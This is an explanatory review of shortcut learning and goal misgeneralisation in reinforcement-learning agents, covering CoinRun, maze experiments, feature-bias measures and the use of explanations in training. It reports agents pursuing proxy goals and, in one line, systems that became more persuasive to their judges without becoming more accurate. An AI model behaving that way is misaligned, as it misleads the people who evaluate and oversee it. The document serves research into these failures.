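# Spurious features in confounded training tasks, and whether explanations lead an agent to the attribute that matters

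## Tasks in which several features predict the reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen, and takes an action. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy, and in current systems it is computed by a neural network. The designer supplies a reward function, which returns a number after each step, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to earn more reward.

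Objects and situations vary along many feature dimensions, such as colour, shape, texture and position. The relevant attribute is the one on which the designer intends the reward to depend. Training is confounded when two or more features always, or nearly always, indicate the same rewarded choice. For example, if an agent earns reward for picking up red objects, and in training all the red objects are round and all the others are square, it can earn just as much by picking up round objects. Roundness is then a spurious feature, one that predicts reward in training but is not the relevant attribute. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature, so it works on the training data but fails when the correlation no longer holds.

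### The coin and the cheese

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels with varied layouts, in which the coin always lay at the right end, next to a wall. After training, the agent reached the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin at random accessible places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, handling the obstacles as well as before.

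In one experiment, a mouse had to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers then placed it at random, the mouse still went to the upper right corner.

The CoinRun agent could have learned either to go right or to go to the tall wall at the end of the level, since both rules fit its behaviour. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels whose end wall the agent could walk through. In all 114 runs in which it reached that wall, the agent passed through and kept moving right. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The same training run had therefore produced different mistaken rules in two parts of the system.

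Both results are a little less clean than they are usually made out to be. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if it couldn't see it. The real agent missed the coin less often, so the coin had some influence. For the maze, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined an agent from the same project whose training cheese lay anywhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. In about 5,000 mazes where the path forks, with one branch leading to the cheese and the other to the corner, the agent reached the cheese roughly 71% of the time. Three distances, such as the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82% accuracy. The same network followed one rule in some mazes and the other rule elsewhere, which is a reason to measure how often an agent follows each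 rule instead of assigning it a single one.

### Why more of the same data does not help

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) uses a notation for text classifiers that also works for agents. Let x be a situation, h1(x) the choice that follows from the relevant attribute (go to the coin), and h2(x) the choice that follows from the spurious feature (go to the right end). Training is perfectly confounded if, in every training case, h1(x) = h2(x) and that choice is rewarded. A deconfounded test consists of cases in which h1(x) and h2(x) differ.

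A policy's total reward in training depends only on what it does in training situations. In each of those situations, an agent that follows h1 and an agent that follows h2 do the same thing and collect the same reward, so their totals are equal. Training on another million levels with the coin at the right end would not change this.

Testing on held-out data from the same source as the training data does not show which feature a model uses. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) considers all functions whose error on the training distribution is below a small threshold. These functions give nearly identical answers on fresh samples from that distribution, so such samples cannot be used to distinguish them. In the paper's example, the photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the background both label every photograph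 correctly. The correct label for one picture of a cow in the desert is enough to show which classifier is right.

Training still ends with one particular policy, so something other than the reward determines which one. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, name two candidates: the model's inductive biases, meaning the assumptions built into its architecture and training algorithm, and random effects such as the network's starting weights. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a related theorem about agents in general. Suppose that the intended objective and another objective have the same optimal policies throughout training but diverge badly elsewhere. Then a training method that may return any agent that is optimal in training may return one that pursues the other objective in new situations. The theorem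 rules out a guarantee that the agent will pursue the intended objective, but it doesn't establish how often the error occurs, because actual methods favour some policies over others.

Measuring the outcome takes a deconfounded test and a count. Si and colleagues define the score, which they call h1-accuracy, as follows, where f(x) is what the trained system does:

h1-accuracy = (number of test cases in which f(x) = h1(x)) ÷ (number of test cases)

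Suppose an agent is tested in 200 new mazes, each with a fork between the cheese and the corner. If it heads for the cheese in 58 and for the corner in 142, its h1-accuracy is 58/200 = 0.29 and its h2-accuracy is 0.71, even if its training reward was perfect. With only two possible choices, the two scores add up to 1, and a score away from 0.5 indicates a feature bias, a tendency to use one feature rather than another when both predict equally well. The cheese should be on the left in half of the mazes and on the right in the other half, because otherwise an agent that always turns left would appear to have a preference. A real agent can also get stuck, and those mazes should be counted separately. If it got stuck in 20 of the 142 mazes counted for the corner, the correct scores would be 0.29 for the cheese, 0.61 for the corner and 0.10 for neither.

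The same design works with physical equipment. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) describes a robot arm trained on two batches of data. Each batch had one fruit (a banana or a watermelon), one camera position and one background (with or without a yellow tablecloth), so fruit, viewpoint and cloth were perfectly confounded. For the test, the researchers put both fruits on the table and asked for the one that had never appeared with the viewpoint and background used in the test.

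### Spurious for whom

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal but arises by chance or from a third variable that drives both quantities. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed the machine-learning literature and found very few papers that relied on a causal definition. Researchers tended to ask whether a correlation was relevant to the task, whether it would hold on new data, whether a person would use it, or whether using it would do harm. A non-causal correlation can still be useful for prediction. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so each helps to predict the other.

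When features are perfectly confounded in training, calling one of them spurious can only mean that it isn't the one the designer wanted. Suppose a designer wanted an agent to run to the end of every level and put a coin there to mark the spot. The training levels and the agent would be the same, but the agent's behaviour with a displaced coin would count as a success. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, write that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". Langosco and colleagues make a similar point about another of their mazes, in which colour and shape no longer occur together at test time. They treat the agent's choice of one feature as a failure only if the designer meant the other.

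On the CoinRun levels the agent trained on, the coin was always at the right end, so rewarding the agent for touching the coin was equivalent to rewarding it for reaching the right end. The game's code rewards touching the coin, and if someone moves the coin, the reward moves with it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) counts the coin goal as correctly specified for this reason, and a causal definition would also pick out the coin. This is correct, but it depends on levels the agent never played. The designer can move the coin to see which feature determines the reward, but an agent cannot run that test if the coin is in the same place on all its levels.

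### When a few cases separate the rules

Perfect confounding is the extreme case. More often, a small share of training cases separate the rules, so the right rule earns slightly more reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses how small this advantage can be, using a true goal (reach the cheese) and a proxy goal (reach the corner). A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, so training on it never penalises optimal pursuit of the proxy. Let α be the share of levels that distinguish the goals, and scale rewards so that the total for a level lies between 0 and 1.

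An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the rest, so its average return is at most α below the optimum. In practice, training stops near the optimum, say within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, training can therefore end with a policy that always goes to the corner. For example, if the cheese is outside the corner in one maze out of a hundred, this policy averages at least 0.99, which is enough for a training run that stops at 0.98. This result, too, shows only what can happen, because the analysis deliberately leaves out inductive bias.

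Experiments suggest that it does happen. Langosco and colleagues let the training cheese fall within a region of the upper right corner and widened the region step by step. Behaviour in fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agent went on using location until the region was quite large, which they found somewhat surprising. (Displacing some of the coins during CoinRun training also reduced the error.)

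Shah and colleagues describe a case where the agent had the information it needed throughout training to tell which objects earned rewards. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. Monsters were nearly always present in the 25-step training episodes, so collecting shields helped the agent avoid losing points. In the 200-step test episodes, the monsters were often gone after a while, but the agent kept gathering shields at the expense of apples, even though only apples had ever earned it a reward. Training on 100-step episodes, which include stretches without monsters, removed the problem.

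Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose having an adversary choose the training levels instead of drawing them from a fixed distribution. The adversary picks the levels on which the current policy has the greatest regret, which is the gap between its reward and the best policy's reward. For a policy that heads for the corner, those are mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so such mazes become common in training. An idealised version provably avoids the error, and in grid-world experiments existing methods of this type were more robust than ordinary training, though not immune. The method works only if the pool contains distinguishing levels and the reward is correct on them. If no level available before deployment is distinguishing, information about which feature matters has to come from outside the reward.

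### Overfitting, wrong rewards and weak agents

A model that has learned a shortcut does well on new examples of the same kind as its training examples, whereas an overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its training examples and does badly on new ones. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance when the locations changed.

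A system can predict held-out data better and still perform the task worse. In imitation learning, a system copies the recorded actions of an expert. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, added a symbol showing the previous action to the screen of the video game Pong. The system trained with the symbol predicted the expert's held-out moves better than the one trained without it, but played worse. They also report other researchers' driving results, in which a system that saw its own past positions predicted held-out data better than one that did not, but drove about half as far (145 against 269 on the distance measure) and had nearly twice as many collisions.

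A wrongly specified reward is a different fault, in which the agent does something unwanted while scoring well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them but were right no more often. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, scores badly at test time on the same reward that trained it. The test reward therefore helps to tell the two faults apart, although *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that one system can have both.

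Low reward can also result from incompetence. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know. In training, a partner always took the correct route, so following the partner was confounded with visiting the spheres in the right order. When the researchers substituted a partner that took a wrong route, the agent followed it skilfully past the obstacles and accumulated negative reward, even though its observations included the reward it had just received. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. Only the failure with the misleading partner is evidence about which rule the agent had learned. That failure also earned less reward, because an agent that stands still or wanders usually ends up near zero.

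### Names for the problem

Several research communities have named this problem separately. De Haan and colleagues use "causal confusion" for cases where an imitator mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. In their example, a driving system brakes only when the brake light on the dashboard is already on. Geirhos and colleagues use the broad term "shortcut learning" for learning rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under changed conditions. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes the spurious correlation, which is in the data, from the shortcut, which appears when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. *Bad Habits* (2023) adds policy confounding, in which an agent's own routines create the correlation because the agent only sees the situations that its usual route leads to.

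*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines underspecification as a training procedure's ability to return many different models with equally good held-out performance. The paper distinguishes this from cases in which the spurious feature carries extra information. For instance, surgeons' ink marks around a suspicious mole may reflect knowledge that is not in the picture, so a model that ignores them loses accuracy on the training distribution. In perfectly confounded training, the right rule and the spurious one perform equally well.

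In goal misgeneralisation, an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) study the broader question of what an agent will pursue in new situations given its training history, whether or not that would be considered a mistake. They trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, then offered each agent 276 pairings of objects, most of which it had never met as goals. The training reward did not constrain these choices, but they were still orderly. For each agent, the researchers used some of the pairings to fit a single score for every object, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairings.

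## Which feature an agent picks when the reward does not decide

### Predictivity, availability and feature bias

A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the correct answer in the training data. In a task with two possible answers, it is the share of training examples that a rule using only that feature gets right. If the background alone gives the right answer for 90 out of 100 bird photographs, its predictivity is 0.9. In perfectly confounded training, the relevant attribute and the spurious feature have the same predictivity, so predictivity cannot explain why a network uses one rather than the other.

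Availability is how easily a network can extract a feature from its input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for whatever makes a model more likely to use a feature than the statistics of the training data would predict. That definition makes it easy to argue in a circle, by saying that the network used colour because colour was more available, then inferring that colour was more available because the network used it. Availability can explain a trained network's choices only if researchers set or measure it without looking at those choices.

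Availability is supposed to explain feature bias. When two features are equally predictive, the h1-accuracy defined above is enough to measure this bias. When one feature is more predictive, a good learner should rely more on it, so a fair measure has to compare the model with the best possible classifier for the same data.

### Measuring availability before training

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured the availability of features in untrained networks. They generated pictures of objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and passed them through two standard image-recognition networks with random weights. They then fitted a linear classifier to the activity in the upper layers to measure how much information it contained about each feature. Colour was the easiest to recover, followed by shape and then texture.

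Next they trained the networks on labels that two features each predicted perfectly. After training, colour was much easier to recover from the network than shape when those two were confounded, and shape was much easier to recover than texture when those two were. This order matched the one in the untrained networks. In some layers, the feature that was harder to recover became even harder to recover than before training, although it predicted every label.

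A network can also rely more on an easy feature when a harder one is the better predictor. In another experiment, the input was a string of 32 ones and zeros. The first 16 encoded an easy feature that a weighted sum could recover, and the other 16 encoded a hard feature that depended on a combination of values (an exclusive-or). With the hard feature's predictivity at 0.9, the network already relied more on the easy feature when its predictivity was 0.8.

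In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures in which colour, shape, size and orientation were perfectly confounded, then tested them on pictures with other combinations. Three different types of network, each trained from ten random starting points, all relied mainly on colour. In two of the types, accuracy on the remaining features was at chance. When the researchers removed colour from the confounded features, the networks relied mainly on size. With photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity were confounded, the networks relied most on ethnicity, though no single attribute accounted for all their correct answers.

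Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preference to the number of settings of a network's weights that implement each rule. Many more settings implement a simple rule, such as sorting by colour, than a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. Another explanation, compatible with this one, is based on the order in which a network learns.

### How the first feature learned holds back the other

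Networks learn by gradient descent, which changes every weight slightly after each batch of examples, in the direction that reduces the error. This favours an available feature, as a small calculation illustrates. Suppose colour and shape agree in every training example, and the colour signal is three times as strong as the shape signal. The model multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the results to get a score m, and gives the correct answer a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). With cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classification, each example contributes a change to the weights proportional to 1 − p.

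1. At the start both weights are zero, so p = 0.5 and the push is 0.5.
2. The algorithm scales the push on each weight by the strength of its signal, so the colour weight grows three times as fast as the shape weight. Colour's contribution to the score (weight times signal) grows nine times as fast.
3. When the score reaches 5, colour contributes 4.5 and shape 0.5. The correct answer now has a probability of 0.993, and the push has shrunk to 0.007.
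4. Learning has almost stopped. In a deconfounded test, where colour and shape favour different answers, the score for colour's answer is 4.5 − 0.5 = 4, and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.98.

The model could have learned to use shape, but colour removed the error it would have learned from. Without the colour signal, training would have continued until shape alone produced a score of 5.

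*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines this effect formally. Let s_i be the strength of feature i, and z_j the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if dz_j/d(s_i²) < 0, so strengthening feature i weakens the final response to feature j. The paper proves, for a very wide network trained with cross-entropy on two classes, that a stronger feature starves a weaker one when their examples partly overlap. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where frequent features slowed the learning of rarer ones.

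A network can end up not using the second feature at all. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Harshay Shah and colleagues in which one half of each image showed a handwritten digit and the other half a vehicle. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. The researchers tried several changes, including larger networks, regularisation and ensembles, but every network relied on the digit alone. Swapping the vehicle did not change the predictions.

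A popular benchmark with coloured digits is weaker evidence, because colour was the better predictor as well as the easier feature. In the version used in *Gradient Starvation*, colour matched the training label in 80% to 90% of images, while digit shape matched it in only 75% because the designers deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on a test with the colours reversed, compared with 73.0% for one trained on grey images.

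Adding a penalty on large outputs raised the test score to 68.4%. The penalty stops the network from becoming so confident that the error signal dies away. The network still learned colour, but it also learned shape. The researchers tuned the penalty on the test conditions, so the result indicates that the network could learn shape from the training data, but not that the penalty would work if the test conditions were unknown. If training is perfectly confounded, even a network that has learned both features has seen no example showing which to follow when they conflict.

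### Varying the two quantities separately

Hermann and colleagues built datasets in which they could vary predictivity and availability independently. For each example they picked a label, +1 or −1, and drew two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut feature and one for the core feature, which is the relevant attribute. Each number came from a bell curve centred on the side of zero that matched the label. A feature's predictivity ρ is the probability that its number has the same sign as the label. Moving the curve's centre further from zero raises ρ. They set availability by multiplying each number by a factor before mixing both into an input of 100 values. A larger factor makes the feature stand out more in the input without changing its predictivity.

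After training, they tested each model on 900 combinations spread evenly over the possible values of the two features. Let A_s be the share of test cases in which the model's answer matches the sign of the shortcut feature, and A_c the share in which it matches the sign of the core feature. Their measure then comes to:

reliance = |2A_s − 1| − |2A_c − 1|

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

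For example, if a model's answers match the shortcut feature in 90% of cases and the core feature in 60%, its reliance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the optimal classifier has a reliance of −0.1, which means it leans slightly towards the core feature, the model's shortcut bias is 0.6 − (−0.1) = 0.7.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied on the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they relied on it even when it was the worse predictor. The bias grew with the number of layers. Linear models, whose output is just a weighted sum of the inputs, had almost none. (The linear model in the calculation above was biased because its two features never disagreed. When they sometimes disagree, a linear model can make up for a faint signal by giving it a larger weight, and the remaining errors push it to do so.)

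The pattern held for images. When the two features were a coloured circle and a coloured square, a standard network relied on whichever was larger, even if the larger one was less predictive. In photographs of birds, enlarging the bird, cutting patches out of the background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds shown in the wrong habitat. These experiments changed availability directly, so they avoid the circular argument.

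Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for how availability and predictivity trade off in a network with one hidden layer of standard nonlinear units. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a × μ, where a is the availability factor and μ is the distance of the bell curve's centre from zero. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to μ = 1.28, and 0.8 to μ = 0.84. The network is therefore more sensitive to a feature that is right 80% of the time than to one that is right 90% of the time if the first is more than 1.28/0.84, or about 1.5, times as available. The derivation assumes a very wide network and tightly clustered data, and it gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

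### What the 2026 kernel account adds

That derivation relies on the neural tangent kernel, a function that describes, for any two inputs, how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. In very wide networks the kernel hardly changes during training, so researchers can calculate in advance what the network will learn first. They split the kernel into patterns, each with an eigenvalue λ. With squared error, the remaining error in a pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where t is training time and η is the learning rate. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, 63% of the error in the slower pattern remains when 99% of the error in the faster one is gone.

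In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) link shortcuts to the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. They analyse linear networks on clustered data, where most examples belong to clusters that fit the shortcut (such as waterbirds over water) and a few to clusters that contradict it. The patterns associated with the large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster.

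Lim and colleagues calculate that longer training does not let the slower features catch up when the examples within clusters vary. Suppose that the centres of the clusters are at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, that cluster k holds a share π_k of the data, and that V is the average variance within clusters. After training with squared error, the pattern for cluster k has a weight of size π_k/(V + π_k). With V = 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 5% gets 0.09. With V = 0.001, the weights are 1.00 and 0.98, so the large cluster's advantage almost disappears.

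This limits what the penalty on large outputs can do. Under squared error, the penalty leaves the relative weights unchanged. Under cross-entropy, a strong penalty moves the network towards the squared-error solution, which still favours the large clusters. This account is compatible with the finding that linear models have almost no shortcut bias, because the two studies use different baselines. Lim and colleagues' formula describes the best linear fit to the training data, while Hermann and colleagues count only reliance beyond that of the best classifier.

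Lim and colleagues also propose measuring availability in real data by how closely a set of labels lines up with the kernel's leading patterns. For photographs of birds and of celebrities, labels based on a shortcut scored higher than the true labels. But the researchers had identified the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions, so this comparison is still partly circular. A test with images of digits avoids this problem. When the researchers enlarged a patch correlated with the label from one pixel to seven by seven, its measured availability rose. Their theory covers shortcuts that arise from unequal group sizes. Perfectly confounded data contain no group that contradicts the shortcut, so only the part of the theory about learning speed applies directly.

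### A yellow gem or a red line

A similar argument applies to agents, which learn from rewards instead of labels. Once an agent reaches its goal almost every time, its rewards rarely differ from those the training algorithm predicts, so its weights change little. To test which feature such an agent has learned by then, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent appeared to follow colour instead of shape, going to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, leaving out mazes where it had to cross the line to get there).

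Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. The agent sees the maze at a much lower resolution than a person does. In a sample of 100 levels, the lower resolution made the line disappear completely about half of the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time.

The researchers built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible, and trained more than 1,000 agents in it. Most experiments used 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training levels. Most agents trained on a yellow line still chose a yellow gem over a red line. But when the choice was between a yellow gem and a green line, many agents chose the line and others the gem, even though the training procedure was the same.

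The explanation starts with the image, which the network receives as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red grid or the green one. An agent that uses the red grid can detect a yellow gem but has trouble detecting a green line, so it goes to the gem and seems to choose by colour. An agent that uses the green grid can detect both objects, and if it goes to the line, it seems to choose by shape. In mazes with a black background, agents split about evenly between a red and a green line. Their choice in that test accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

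The remaining 44% is a sizeable gap, and one result contradicts the explanation. Agents trained on a red line against black could find it only through the red grid, where a yellow line looks the same. If the explanation were right, they would have chosen a yellow line over a red gem, but about half went to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain this. They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. That test alone would give little reason to conclude that agents favour colour.

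### Crosses, diamonds and earlier training

Brown and Young found that shape influenced their agents more than colour did. Their training goals came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), which makes 12 objects. They trained one agent on each object, then trained copies of each agent further on each of the eight black or red objects, which added 96 agents and brought the total to 108. The tests added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and each agent played 100 mazes with each pair.

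The object scores mentioned earlier rest on the assumption that the probability of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. They predicted 89.73% of the agents' remaining preferences, excluding near-ties. This figure is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

Agents favoured shape over colour on average, but not in every case. An agent trained on a red cross strongly favoured crosses over red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly favoured red objects and was only weakly drawn to diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of all the features.

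Agents kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds as well as crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, the earlier training also held back new learning. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross became more strongly drawn to red, but was much less drawn to crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation, because the agent could already find the new goal by its colour.

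The researchers built a model, called latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers. From these it calculates a value for each feature, and the value v of an object is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. The probability that the agent reaches an object that is alone in the maze is e^v/(1 + e^v). To simulate training, the model raises the value of the goal object until it approaches a fixed target, and divides the increase between the object's features according to how quickly the network learns each one. The researchers estimated these learning speeds, and each feature's influence on the others, from the agents' behaviour.

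A simplified calculation with their estimates reproduces the effect of earlier training. It leaves out how features influence one another and starts all values at zero. The target is 1.43, and the learning speeds are about 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.41 |

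In the second row, training on the red diamond has already given red a value of 0.81, so the red cross starts only 0.63 below the target. Further training divides that 0.63 between the two features, whereas an agent that trains on the red cross from the beginning divides the full 1.43.

The full model has 57 adjustable parameters for all 298 agents. Its prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing and 0.125 for the best possible fit with a separate value for every feature in every agent. The error rose to 0.204 in a version that considered only the last stage of training, but was 0.153 in one that ignored the order of the stages, so order made little difference overall. Brown and Young used one type of network and trained each agent with a single seed. Because the seed mattered so much in the yellow-line mazes, the study's averages are more trustworthy than the result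 for any one agent.

### Why the studies disagree about colour and shape

Some of the disagreement comes from the objects. In the original yellow-line maze, objects that remained visible were often only one to four pixels in size, which leaves very little shape to detect. Brown and Young drew each object in a square of 16 by 16 pixels. One of their colours matched the walls, which lowered the average for colour, and their network learned one of their shapes, the cross, much faster than anything else. By their estimates, the network learned red and blue faster than the diamond, so a study limited to red and blue diamonds might well have reported a preference for colour. The networks also differed between the studies. In addition, a yellow goal gives an agent two colour grids to choose from, while a red or blue goal gives it only one.

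Researchers also disagree about which features image classifiers rely on. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting two against each other. They found that convolutional networks, the usual type for images, relied mostly on local shape, although many researchers have held that these networks are biased towards texture. The results also depended on the field. Models for everyday photographs relied most on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

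The training procedure can also affect which feature an agent picks. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), ordinary gradient descent in simple linear networks learns the strongest components of the data first and the others one by one, while an idealised form of Muon, a newer training algorithm, learns them all at the same speed. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that training a network on the hard feature first narrows the gap between the hard and easy features but does not close it. The amount of data can also change the choice. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that a network moves from a simple feature to a complex one only when the complex one predicts the data enough better to justify its extra complexity. In perfectly confounded training the complex feature never predicts better, so on this theory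 more data would not make the network switch.

A ranking such as "colour before shape" therefore describes a particular combination of images, network and training history. Agents trained without explanations on the odd-one-out task described below also favour colour, and language models have their own feature biases. Hermann and Lampinen suggest examining an untrained network to predict, with little compute, which features it will use. That would probably not have worked for the red and green grids in the yellow-line mazes, where the two were about equally available and the choice between them depended on the random seed.

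## What an explanation is and how it enters training

When the reward does not determine which feature matters, a designer can supply the missing information in words. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) trained agents to predict short sentences about the objects they encountered and the choices they made, and compared them with agents trained on reward alone.

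In this research, an explanation is a string of words that indicates a relationship between the situation, the agent's behaviour and the abstract structure of the task. For example, if an agent has just turned on an oven, "Turning on the oven heats it up, to prepare for baking" connects its action to the goal of the task. "The oven is silver" may also be true, but it isn't an explanation, because it has nothing to do with what the agent did or what the task requires. The same words could be an explanation if the task were to find the silver appliance in a kitchen, so whether a sentence qualifies depends on its context as well as its wording.

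Slides by Lampinen and colleagues give an everyday example. Someone tells a programmer that a program won't compile because the installed version of CUDA, a software package for graphics chips, is old. The programmer learns what went wrong this time and what to check next time.

### What explaining does for human learners

The definition draws on psychology. Lombrozo and Carey (2006), in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, asked adults to judge explanations that cite a function, such as "because larger dishes are more sensitive" for the size of a satellite dish. People accepted these explanations if the function had helped cause the thing being explained and the process fitted a general pattern. Lombrozo and Carey propose that explanations serve to pick out information useful for predicting and influencing future cases. Someone explaining a forest fire mentions the unattended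 campfire and leaves out the oxygen, although the fire needed both, because a campfire makes the difference from one case to the next.

Trying to explain something also changes what people learn about it. In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, Williams and Lombrozo (2010) showed 150 people eight robots of two types. Body shape indicated the type of six robots. Feet indicated the type of all eight, pointy for one type and flat for the other, but this rule was harder to notice because each robot's feet had a different shape. Half the participants explained why each robot might belong to its type, and the other half described each robot. Afterwards, 26 of the 75 explainers reported the rule about feet, compared with 6 of the 75 describers. The describers had mentioned feet more often, so paying attention to feet was not enough to discover the rule. However, the describers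 remembered the details of most robots better.

The same tendency can hinder learning. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, had people sort ten vehicles into two categories. The climate a vehicle suited, hot or cold, predicted its category for eight of the ten. Each vehicle also had a unique colour, so people could sort all ten correctly by memorising which colours belonged to which category. Of those who explained as they studied, 52% never sorted all ten correctly within the 15 rounds allowed, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud instead.

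In *Explaining Constrains Causal Learning in Childhood*, Walker, Lombrozo and colleagues (2017) showed five-year-olds blocks whose colour and size both perfectly predicted whether a machine would play music. Children who had to explain each outcome were more likely than those who only reported it to favour the hypothesis that fitted their prior knowledge. In another experiment, colour predicted the outcome for all eight blocks and size for only six, but size fitted prior knowledge better. Explainers were again more likely to rely on prior knowledge. Explaining a confounded pattern to oneself adds no evidence about which feature is responsible, so the learner falls back on earlier beliefs.

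Participants in the human studies came up with their own explanations. Lampinen and colleagues' agents started with no knowledge of language and learned to reproduce sentences from a program that had access to the right answer. The human studies are a reason to try explanations on agents, but they provide little evidence about how such training would work.

### Finding the odd one out

The agents' task was to find the odd one out among four objects. In the two-dimensional version, the agent moves around a room of nine by nine squares, which it sees from above. The objects vary in colour (19 possibilities), shape (11), texture (6) and type of position (4, such as in a corner). In each episode, one object is unique along one dimension. The agent earns a reward of 1 for walking onto that object and nothing for walking onto another. The relevant dimension changes between episodes, and along the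 other three dimensions the features come in pairs, as in this example:

| Object | Colour | Texture | Shape | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | horizontal stripes | triangle | corner |
| B | red | checkers | tee | centre |
| C | green | checkers | triangle | centre |
| D | green | checkers | tee | corner |

Object A is the odd one out because of its texture. The agent has to consider all four objects because their shapes and colors come in pairs. If it looked only at A, B and C, A would be the only striped object, B the only tee and C the only green one.

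During training, the environment generates two types of explanation. A property explanation describes an object when the agent is next to it, before the agent chooses. For object A, this would be "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". A reward explanation follows the choice. If the agent chose A, the explanation would be "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". If the agent chose D, it would be "Incorrect because other objects are green checkered tees or in-the-corner".

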